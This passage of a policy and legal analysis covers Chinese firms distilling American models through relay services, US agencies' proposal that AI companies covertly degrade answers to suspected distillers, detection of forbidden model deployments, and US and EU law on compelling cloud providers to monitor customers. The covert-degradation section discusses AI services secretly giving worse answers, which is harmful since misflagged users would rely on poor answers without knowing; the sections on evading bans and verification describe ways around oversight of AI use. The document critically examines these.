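The researchers then examined one cluster of 304 relays in the United States. More than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to it, and over eight days in late August they uploaded about 14 terabytes and downloaded more than 7. This sounds like a lot, but it averages

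14 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits ÷ 691,200 seconds ≈ 160 megabits per second,

about as much as 32 high-definition video streams. A telecom company looking for unusually heavy traffic would have passed over it. Team Cymru could find the cluster because it knew which addresses were relays.

Seventeen relays sent traffic straight to Anthropic. They uploaded about 81 gigabytes and downloaded 1.4 gigabytes, a ratio of 58 to 1, which the researchers thought could be consistent with large-scale automated querying. The researchers could not confirm that anyone was distilling a model, because they could not see the questions or answers. The ratio is also weak evidence of distillation. A coding assistant typically sends the conversation so far and long stretches of a program with each request, and may get back only a few lines. Someone collecting long written-out reasoning would want to download more relative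 to what they uploaded.

Relays also have many customers who do not train models. According to Lawfare, they include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists, who may pay 70 to 90 per cent less than the official price. Some relay operators sell records of their customers' conversations to model makers, so a student's homework question may end up as training data. Anthropic says SenseTime bought conversations with Claude from such vendors. Examining the original requests could not have revealed this, because a request becomes part of a distillation campaign only when someone later sells the answer.

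### Secretly worse answers

The most contentious recommendation is that AI companies alter answers without telling the recipient. For suspected distillers, the agencies propose measures such as giving less detailed reasoning, varying the style or switching to a weaker model. They would let companies change the substance of the answers once they have confirmed the abuse. Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, likewise says the covert changes are meant for requests judged malicious with high confidence.

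The argument for secrecy is that a ban alerts the offender. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. A distiller who doesn't notice the change may keep collecting poor training data for weeks.

The Next Web objects that every false alarm gives an ordinary customer worse answers with no way to know. As with covert training, the proportion of false alarms depends heavily on how rare offenders are. Suppose that a service has 10 million accounts, of which 10,000 belong to distillers, and that its detector finds 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. It would flag 9,000 distillers and 9,990 other customers, so more than half of those getting worse answers would have done nothing wrong.

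Secretly altered answers are also more likely to fool innocent users than the Chinese companies, which the agencies say systematically check the quality of answers to detect countermeasures. A student or a small business does not, and might rely on a poor answer about a contract or a medicine. Customers banned by mistake can complain, but those given altered answers by mistake would not know to, so the AI company could not learn its error rate from complaints, much as banks seldom learn whether their reports were right.

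The agencies foresaw that safety researchers and outside evaluators might unknowingly test a model whose answers a company had weakened, and publish results about the wrong model. Companies should therefore tell them about such changes.

### Whether anyone broke the law

The agencies accuse the Chinese companies of violating American AI companies' terms of use. Some press reports went further. CyberScoop, for example, wrote that the government was accusing the companies of "illegally" distilling American models. Breaking terms of use is normally a matter for a civil lawsuit, and it doesn't make the resulting model unlawful to own or run.

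Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published in February 2026, explains that the company chose, for national security reasons, not to sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. No statute required this exclusion. Someone in Shanghai who reaches Claude through a relay breaks Anthropic's rules but may not break any American law.

The strongest argument that a crime occurred concerns how the relays got their accounts. Anthropic alleges the use of false identities, stolen payment cards and stolen keys (the codes a customer's software uses to log in). If this is true, somebody committed fraud, regardless of how the models' answers were later used. But the culprit may be a relay operator rather than an AI company that bought the operator's service, and prosecutors would have to show what the AI company knew. MiniMax would find it harder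 than most to claim ignorance, because Anthropic says MiniMax ran its own relay through a shell company. Not every relay depends on fraud. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* mentions tactics that may be technically legal, such as reselling unused quotas or splitting one subscription among several users.

The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes unauthorised access to computers. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court declined to apply it to a police officer who searched a database he was allowed to use, but for a forbidden purpose. A paying customer who trains a model on the answers could make a similar argument, but someone who logs in with a stolen key could not. Trade-secret law might protect the reasoning that Anthropic tries to hide from customers, but would be harder to apply to the answers it sells.

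A rule against all distillation would also affect American companies. According to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, OpenAI says Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination to using OpenAI's outputs to train xAI's models.

US lawmakers were considering penalties for Chinese companies when the advisory came out, and according to The Next Web, such advisories tend to come shortly before talk of sanctions. A later export rule, from November 2026, is poorly suited to dealing with thousands of small accounts under false names, because none of them rents chips.

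### Recognising an unlawful deployment

A government might also want to stop someone from running a finished model, either because it has banned the model or has banned certain people from using it. Existing compute thresholds don't help with this. Ansari's *Beyond Training* finds that the EU, US and British schemes it compares all depend on training compute and attach no duty to inference.

The number of chips involved is also much smaller. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so 25 of them could store a model with a trillion weights, which takes up 2 terabytes, and a few more could hold the working data. Twenty-five is about a thirtieth of the roughly 750 H100s that count as "significant" under the export rule. Serving millions of people takes many more chips, but a state laboratory or a criminal group may need only one copy of the model.

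#### A forbidden model

Telemetry may show that chips are running a model rather than training one, but it can't easily show which model. Removing a model's safety training changes the values of its weights but not their number, so the altered version does the same amount of arithmetic for each word and would probably produce nearly the same readings.

An agency that has a copy of the forbidden model can check whether a suspicious service is using it by sending both the same test questions and comparing the answers. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* reports that CISPA, a German research centre, did something similar when it ran a standard test on relays that claimed to offer Google's Gemini 2.5. Relays sometimes substitute a cheaper model for the one a customer has selected. The method works only on services that accept questions from strangers, and an operator could recognise the test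 and answer it with a different model.

The Moonshot case suggests that ordinary users would be unlikely to notice unauthorized use of a model. According to Anthropic, people who asked for Kimi received Claude's answers without knowing it. Anthropic could tell because the requests reached its own servers. If someone had stolen Claude's weights and run them on private machines, Anthropic would have received no requests.

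Ansari rated 20 methods of monitoring, verifying or controlling inference. Fifteen already have some commercial technology, but he considers none adequate when a state with advanced capabilities runs the model. Such an operator could lie about which model it is running or interfere with the hardware meant to prove it. The ratings are largely one person's judgement, though a second rater checked seven of them, agreeing exactly on five and differing by one step on the other two. They also cover only large commercial providers, which receive no requests from someone who downloads an open model and runs it at home.

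#### Forbidden users

If a forbidden user runs a lawful model, the chip activity looks normal, so the evidence has to come from the customer's identity, location and requests. Ansari points out that identity checks are harder to apply to the use of a model than to training, where a provider deals with a few large customers over long periods. A popular model receives enormous numbers of small requests, many written by software.

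Anthropic encountered this problem in May 2026, when one of its filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where it doesn't offer Claude. It banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

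Few of the people Anthropic finds in this way are doing anything alarming. It searched 30 days of activity connected with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. A rule based on nationality or employer would have excluded all of them, while one based on dangerous content would have let most through but might have missed some of the worrying ones, because the same work on toxins can lead to a painkiller or a poison. Anthropic now thinks the most capable biological tools should go only to users whose institutions it has checked.

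The platform also hid its traffic by using a service that does not retain customers' data. Anthropic argues that detecting misuse requires keeping at least some data. But hospitals and law firms choose such services so that no one else stores their patients' and clients' information, and they would lose that protection if the services kept data.

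## Whether US and European law allows cloud providers to be made to monitor customers

A government can't simply order cloud providers to examine everything their customers do to find forbidden AI training or forbidden users. In the United States, the main obstacle is the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches and usually requires officials looking for evidence of a crime to get a warrant from a judge. The First Amendment, which protects free speech, limits what the government can force a company to say. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) applies both amendments to cloud providers.

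No court seems to have ruled on such a scheme yet, so any answer has to draw on cases about child-abuse images, bank records and mobile phones. The table lists four demands, from mildest to most intrusive, and the likely result of each under those cases.

| Demand on the provider | Likely result under the US Constitution | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Report unlawful training it already knows about | Lawful | How hard a provider must look to avoid a charge of wilful blindness |
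| Report every customer above a threshold of chip-hours | Lawful | Whether courts extend their rulings on phone records to other business records |
| Run a classifier on every customer's telemetry | Could go either way | Whether reading telemetry counts as a search |
| Inspect customers' code, data and models | Unlawful without a warrant | Whether a customer can consent through the terms of service |

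### Reporting what a provider already knows

The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government. Under the private search doctrine, if a company looks through a customer's files for its own reasons and tells the police what it found, the police may use the information, as long as they look no further than the company did. But a company that searches mainly to help the government becomes its agent, and the Fourth Amendment then applies to the company's search.

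The Supreme Court has given no clear test for when this happens, so the federal appeals courts, called circuits, have made their own. The Fifth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits ask whether the government knew of the search and accepted it, and whether the company meant to help the government or to serve its own ends. The Sixth and Eighth Circuits ask whether the company performed a public function, acted under compulsion or cooperated with the government, any one of which is enough.

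Most of the case law concerns child-abuse images. The US statute requires companies only to report the images they discover, although Heim and colleagues describe the laws on such images as obliging providers to detect and report them. Google looks for the images without being required to, using software that calculates a code, or hash, from each file and compares it with the hashes of known images. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), the Sixth Circuit held that this did not make Google a government agent, because no statute compelled the matching. In *United States v. Bebris* (2021), the Seventh Circuit accepted Facebook's bare statement that it had "an independent business purpose" for monitoring its platform.

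Lu concludes that the 2024 proposal on cloud providers would not have made them government agents either, since it required them to report only training they knew about. This is probably right for a customer whose contract describes the model. It is less certain for other customers, because the proposal's penalties for wilful blindness would have given a cautious provider a reason to check what those customers were training.

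### Reporting chip-hours

Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. The doctrine comes from two Supreme Court cases, one in 1976 about a customer's cheques and deposit slips at a bank, and *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), about the numbers someone had dialled. Lu expects the doctrine to cover the amount of compute a customer buys and the logs of its use, because providers need these for ordinary business.

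Since Lu's article appeared, the US Supreme Court has narrowed the doctrine in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a case about a robbery at a credit union in Virginia. The police had obtained a warrant for Google's records of every phone within 150 metres of the credit union around the time of the robbery. Google's Location History service logged a phone's position about every two minutes. The government argued that no search had taken place, because users had chosen to turn the service on and the police had looked at only two hours of data.

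The Court rejected both arguments. It reasoned that location records reveal far more than cheques or dialled numbers, and that people don't really choose to share them, since they can hardly live without a phone. SCOTUSblog's *Chatrie v. United States* gives the vote as 6 to 3. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) had already protected days or months of location records held by phone companies. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains that the new question was whether a few hours of data held by a technology company deserved the same protection.

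Neither of the Court's reasons applies well to a bill for 10,000 chips. The bill shows a company's spending rather than a person's movements, and people don't need a frontier-sized cluster to take part in modern society. The Court also left its rulings on bank records and dialled numbers in place. Justice Alito, who dissented, wrote that purchase histories, search histories and payment logs still fall within the third-party doctrine, but he feared that the majority's reasoning would soon be extended to them. Not all lower courts have moved in that direction. According to Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court has held that people generally can't expect privacy in their unprotected Google search records.

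A log of the IP addresses used to access an account is easier to challenge than the bill. Several appeal courts have held that IP addresses are not protected. The Seventh Circuit distinguished them from phone-location records because a user has to do something to create them, whereas a phone reports its position whenever it is on. In *Chatrie* the Supreme Court gave that distinction little weight, because almost everything people do on a phone requires some action by the user. A court might now be more willing to protect the log of addresses that the 2024 proposal would have required, since the log shows roughly where an engineer was each day.

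A requirement to report chip-hours should also survive a First Amendment challenge. The amendment protects the right not to speak, but under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) the government may make a business disclose information that is purely factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome to provide. The number of chips a customer rented meets that standard, but a statement that the customer's model could help hackers may not meet it, because it is a judgement about something the provider can't see. Lu therefore expects courts to examine a duty to assess models more strictly than a duty to report figures.

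### Running a classifier on telemetry

A law requiring providers to search every customer's telemetry for signs of training would compel the search itself. No law did so in the child-abuse cases, and that mattered most in *Miller* (2020). Providers could argue that they have their own reasons to search, since they already read telemetry to manage their machines, and Amazon and Google forbid illegal uses of their clouds. But Lu finds no public sign that the leading providers study what their customers train, and a provider that began only after a law required it could hardly claim to be acting for its own reasons. A court would probably treat it as the government's agent.

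That would decide the case only if reading telemetry is a search. The government could argue that the readings describe the provider's own chips and that the provider collects them for its own purposes. But phone companies also collected location records for their own purposes, and the Supreme Court protected those records in *Carpenter*. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), it held that police had searched a house when they used a thermal camera to measure the heat coming from it. A classifier similarly uses physical readings to infer what is happening out of sight. The *Kyllo* decision relied heavily on the special protection of the home, however, so it may not extend to rented servers.

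Justice Gorsuch agreed with the majority's result in *Chatrie* but based his reasoning on whether the data were the user's property. He concluded that the government had searched the data when it compelled Google to go through them. By that reasoning, compelling a provider to scan a customer's files would be a search even if the government received only the result. His argument helps customers less with telemetry, because they usually don't own, edit or delete those readings the way users could with Location History.

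#### Flags that no employee has reviewed

US appeals courts disagree about whether officers need a warrant to open files that a provider's software has flagged. In *United States v. Reddick* (2018), the Fifth Circuit held that an officer who opened a flagged file was merely confirming what the match had shown. In *Miller* (2020), the Sixth Circuit also allowed an officer to open flagged files without a warrant, because it accepted that Google's matching was reliable. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in *United States v. Wilson* (2021), because nobody at Google had looked at the flagged files and the officer who opened them therefore learned something that Google did not know. The Tenth Circuit had reached a similar result in 2016 about an email that AOL had not examined.

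Even *Reddick* and *Miller* give little support to an agency that wants to open a customer's files because a training classifier flagged the customer. A matching hash shows that a file is almost certainly identical to a known image. A classifier gives only a probability, and most of its flags will be wrong if covert training is rare. Even a correct flag wouldn't show what the model was for.

A provider could ask an employee to review each flag before reporting it. Lu points out that this review makes it easier for officials to rely on the private search doctrine, but the provider also needs a business reason for it other than helping the government. An agency can avoid most of this problem by using a flag only as a reason to write to the customer and ask what the job is.

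#### Foreign customers

The customer's nationality may matter more than Lu's analysis suggests. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not apply to a search of a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico. A foreign company renting American chips from abroad may therefore have no right to object, though the comparison is imperfect because its data would be on machines in the United States. A rule that covered only foreign customers would be easier to defend than one that covered everybody. But if a provider can't reliably tell foreign customers from American ones, it will also run its classifier on Americans.

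### Inspecting content

*Chatrie* makes it hard to defend a law requiring cloud providers to inspect customers' files. The majority compared Location History to emails, documents and photographs, which users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them. A developer's code, training data and weights fit that description at least as well as a record of someone's movements does.

An agency could still inspect content with a warrant. It might also argue that AI companies deserve less protection than individuals. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed warrantless inspections in "pervasively regulated industries". AI development in the United States is not such an industry, since the main federal measures for American developers are voluntary. A licensing law with regular inspections could change that.

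#### Kerr's argument about encryption

Many customers encrypt their files. Some scholars argue that encryption strengthens a customer's claim to privacy, comparing it to a locked case, which the police generally need a warrant to open. In 2009, a federal court in Texas similarly likened encrypted files to objects in an opaque container.

Orin Kerr, a law professor, disagreed in 2001, arguing that encryption can't create a right to privacy, partly because it resembles writing in code or in a foreign language. The Fourth Amendment has never protected people from officials who manage to understand such writing. His critics reply that encryption is a way of keeping people out, because someone may work out a simple code or learn a language, but nobody can guess a modern encryption key.

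Lu sides with the critics and notes that the Supreme Court has paid more attention to technology since Kerr wrote. *Chatrie* makes the dispute less important for cloud monitoring, because the majority's comparison with emails and documents didn't depend on whether they were encrypted. Kerr's argument would matter most if an agency had obtained encrypted files lawfully and then found a way to read them. The Supreme Court has not decided that question.

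#### Consent through the terms of service

A search needs no warrant if the customer voluntarily agrees to it, and a provider could write such an agreement into its terms. Courts are divided on whether such terms remove the need for a warrant. In *United States v. Bohannon* (2020), a federal court in California held that a Microsoft customer had consented to a scan of his cloud folders by accepting terms that let Microsoft examine them to enforce its rules. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the Sixth Circuit held that people could expect their emails to be private even though the provider's terms gave it access.

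Whether terms of service count as consent can depend on their wording. In *United States v. DiTomasso* (2014), a federal court in New York examined the policies of two services. One mentioned law enforcement only in passing, while the other made clear that the company would actively help the police. The court accepted only the second as consent. Kerr thinks terms of service should be irrelevant to consent, and Lu notes that most people scroll past them.

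The last objection is weaker when the customer is a company that rents thousands of chips, because its lawyers probably read and negotiate the contract. But according to Lu, the terms of Amazon, Microsoft and Google leave customers in control of their data, and none includes a clause saying that the provider will monitor content for law enforcement. The providers could add one, but if the government ordered all of them to do so, a customer could reasonably say that it had no choice.

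### Confidential computing and orders to decrypt

Even a valid warrant may produce only files that nobody at the provider can read. Providers already encrypt most data in storage and on the way between machines, but a chip normally has to decrypt data before it can work on them. Confidential computing keeps the readable data inside a protected part of the hardware:

1. The hardware sets aside an isolated area that the provider's staff and system software can't enter.
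2. It sends the customer a signed statement of what software is running there.
3. If the customer is satisfied, it releases its encryption key to that area.
4. The hardware decrypts the data inside the area, does the work and encrypts whatever leaves it.

Microsoft, Amazon and Google all offer versions of this. According to Lu, Amazon's maintenance staff can work on the protected machines only through a small set of commands, none of which gives access to customer data. Google advertises its version for AI work.

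Even with confidential computing, the provider has its customer records and bills, and it can usually measure a machine's external traffic and power draw. The technology therefore hardly affects a rule based on chip-hours, and a classifier might still work using the traffic and power measurements. But an order to inspect content would require the provider to build a backdoor into its own protection or stop offering confidential computing to large customers.

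Lu argues that an order to build a backdoor would violate the First Amendment. Several courts have treated computer code as a form of speech, and a provider that promises privacy would have to write code that contradicts its promise. The government would then have to show that the order was narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose. Lu thinks the government would fail to show this, because a backdoor would affect all customers to catch very few. Those few could also encrypt their data before uploading it.

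This is less certain than Lu's conclusions on the Fourth Amendment. Courts distinguish code that expresses ideas from code that merely makes a machine work, and a judge might well decide that a backdoor belongs in the second group. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the best-known ruling that encryption code is speech, its decision in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*. Apple raised a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to unlock a gunman's iPhone. The FBI got into the phone another way, and no court settled the question.

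Companies can also change a product so that they no longer hold the data the government wants. In July 2025 Google moved Location History from its servers to users' phones, and it says it can no longer answer the kind of warrant used against Chatrie.

### Limits on informal cooperation

An agency that can't lawfully order monitoring might ask a provider to help voluntarily. But the Stored Communications Act of 1986 forbids companies that offer communication, storage or processing services to the public from knowingly giving the government a customer's content or records, unless an exception applies.

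A provider may disclose records if the customer consents, if disclosure is necessary to protect the provider's own rights or property, or if the provider believes in good faith that there is an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. The second exception covers a customer who pays with a stolen card, but none of the three covers one who pays in full and trains a large model, unless the provider has reason to fear imminent harm. An official who meets a provider's security staff at a cyber-defence group therefore can't lawfully obtain a list of the provider's largest AI customers by asking informally.

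If the agency uses legal process, it needs stronger grounds for more sensitive information:

- A subpoena is enough for a customer's name, address, means of payment, connection times and network addresses.
- For most other records, including chip-hours, investigators need a court order. They must give specific facts showing reasonable grounds to believe that the records are relevant to an ongoing criminal investigation.
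- For content, the safe course is a warrant, especially since *Warshak*.

These rules work reasonably well for a named suspect. They would hardly support a request for every customer with more than 10,000 chips, because an agency would have no specific facts about most of those customers. The Sacramento scheme failed under a state law on electricity data for much the same reason. Congress could create a reporting duty that overrides the Stored Communications Act, but an agency that tried to do so by regulation alone would probably be sued.

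The act has two notable gaps. It does not stop a provider from giving customer records, as opposed to content, to another company, so providers could pool records in a private consortium. If the consortium then routinely passed the records to an agency, a customer could argue that the consortium was only a way around the ban. The act also covers only services offered to the public, so it does not protect a developer that uses its own data centre, and it may not protect one whose cloud partner serves no other customers.

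### European law

EU courts look closely at laws that make companies store data about everybody. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telecom companies keep records of all their customers' communications for six months to two years. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), the court held that national laws may not make companies keep such records on all their customers to fight crime, even serious crime.

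The court allowed exceptions in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020). A government may order general retention for a limited period if it faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable. A court or independent body must be able to review the order. To fight serious crime, a government may order retention aimed at particular groups or places. It may also require companies to keep the identities of all their users and, under stricter conditions, the IP addresses assigned to their connections. The court also held that national law may not require hosting companies to retain personal data on all their users indiscriminately.

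A rule requiring cloud providers to keep billing and identity records for a few very large customers would be much easier to defend than these telecom laws. Most of those customers would be companies, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects only individuals. The GDPR would still cover named contacts, individual owners and logs of which employees connected and from where. A law requiring providers to collect such data must be clear and proportionate to its purpose.

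A duty to run a classifier on every customer would be harder to impose. The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online intermediaries, forbids any general duty on hosting companies to monitor what they store or to look actively for signs of illegal activity. The act treats cloud storage as hosting, but it is less clear whether renting out raw chips counts. EU legislators could write an exception into a new law, but a national parliament could not override the act on its own.

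Any new law would also have to respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. In *La Quadrature du Net*, the EU's Court of Justice allowed automated analysis of all users' telecom data only during a serious threat to national security, and only if a person re-examined each positive result before anyone acted on it. Chip telemetry reveals less about individuals than telecom data does, so the court might be more lenient. But a developer's failure to notify the European Commission about a large model is neither a serious crime nor, in most cases, a threat to national security. General access to content would be the hardest to justify, because the court said in *Schrems* (2015) that letting authorities read electronic communications on a general basis violates the essence of the right to private life.

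European law also restricts informal help. In a 2023 case about Meta, the court held that a company usually can't justify collecting personal data by saying it wants to share them with the police to prevent crime in general. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign authority's order is not enough by itself to make a company hand over personal data from the EU. A US rule requiring regular reports on European customers could therefore leave a provider with conflicting duties, at least where the reports cover individuals.

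### Designs that reduce the intrusion

Lu recommends limiting reports to objective figures the provider already has, such as compute used, and limiting the number of companies covered. A high threshold does both and avoids most constitutional objections. Lu concedes that the regulator then learns less, because the easiest figures to collect are not the ones most closely connected with danger. A developer can also stay just below the threshold.

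Lu also suggests chips that measure and report how much compute was used and where, without revealing the customer's data. That would give a regulator more detail than the customer's bill does. But the regulator would have to trust the chips to measure correctly, and older chips would lack the feature.

#### Reports without names

Providers could identify customers by number until an agency had a reason to ask for a name. In *Chatrie*, Google similarly gave the police data without names on 19 phones, then further data on nine, and finally the names of three users. The Supreme Court still held that the police had conducted a search, so the Fourth Amendment can apply even when names are removed.

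Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, criticised the procedure because no judge checked the second and third stages. The officers first asked for more data and account details on all 19 phones, and they shortened the list only because Google insisted. A rule on monitoring compute could require a judge's approval before an agency learns a customer's name. Replacing names with numbers would still conceal little if people in the industry could guess who rents the largest clusters.

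#### Warrants for content

A rule could let agencies collect chip-hours routinely but require a warrant for anything inside the customer's account. For a warrant, investigators need probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will produce evidence of a crime. A large computing bill isn't enough, since training a large model is usually lawful. Many AI duties are regulatory, so breaching them may not be a crime. If the customer uses confidential computing, the agency may have to demand the key from the customer, who would then learn of the investigation and may be abroad.

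Warrants can also become routine. Google received its first warrant for data on all phones near a crime scene in 2016. It received 982 such warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. A person who later proves that a warrant was unlawful may gain little. The trial court in *Chatrie* found that the warrant plainly violated the Fourth Amendment, but it admitted the evidence because the officers had relied on the warrant in good faith.

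#### Deletion and audit

Deleting old records limits what a hacker can steal and what an agency can later search for an unrelated purpose, but it may also destroy evidence of a violation. The US government has five years to bring an export-control case, so a provider that deleted its records after two years could leave investigators without evidence. One compromise is to delete access logs and telemetry early but keep billing records and the customer's verified identity. Investigators could then still prove that a company rented the chips, but perhaps not what it did with them.

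An outside auditor could check who searched the records and why, and how many flags proved correct. Knowing how many were correct would be especially valuable, because neither bank reports nor the Sacramento lists came with a reliable error rate. For the auditor to see every search, the provider's software would have to log each one automatically and prevent both the provider and the agency from editing the log.
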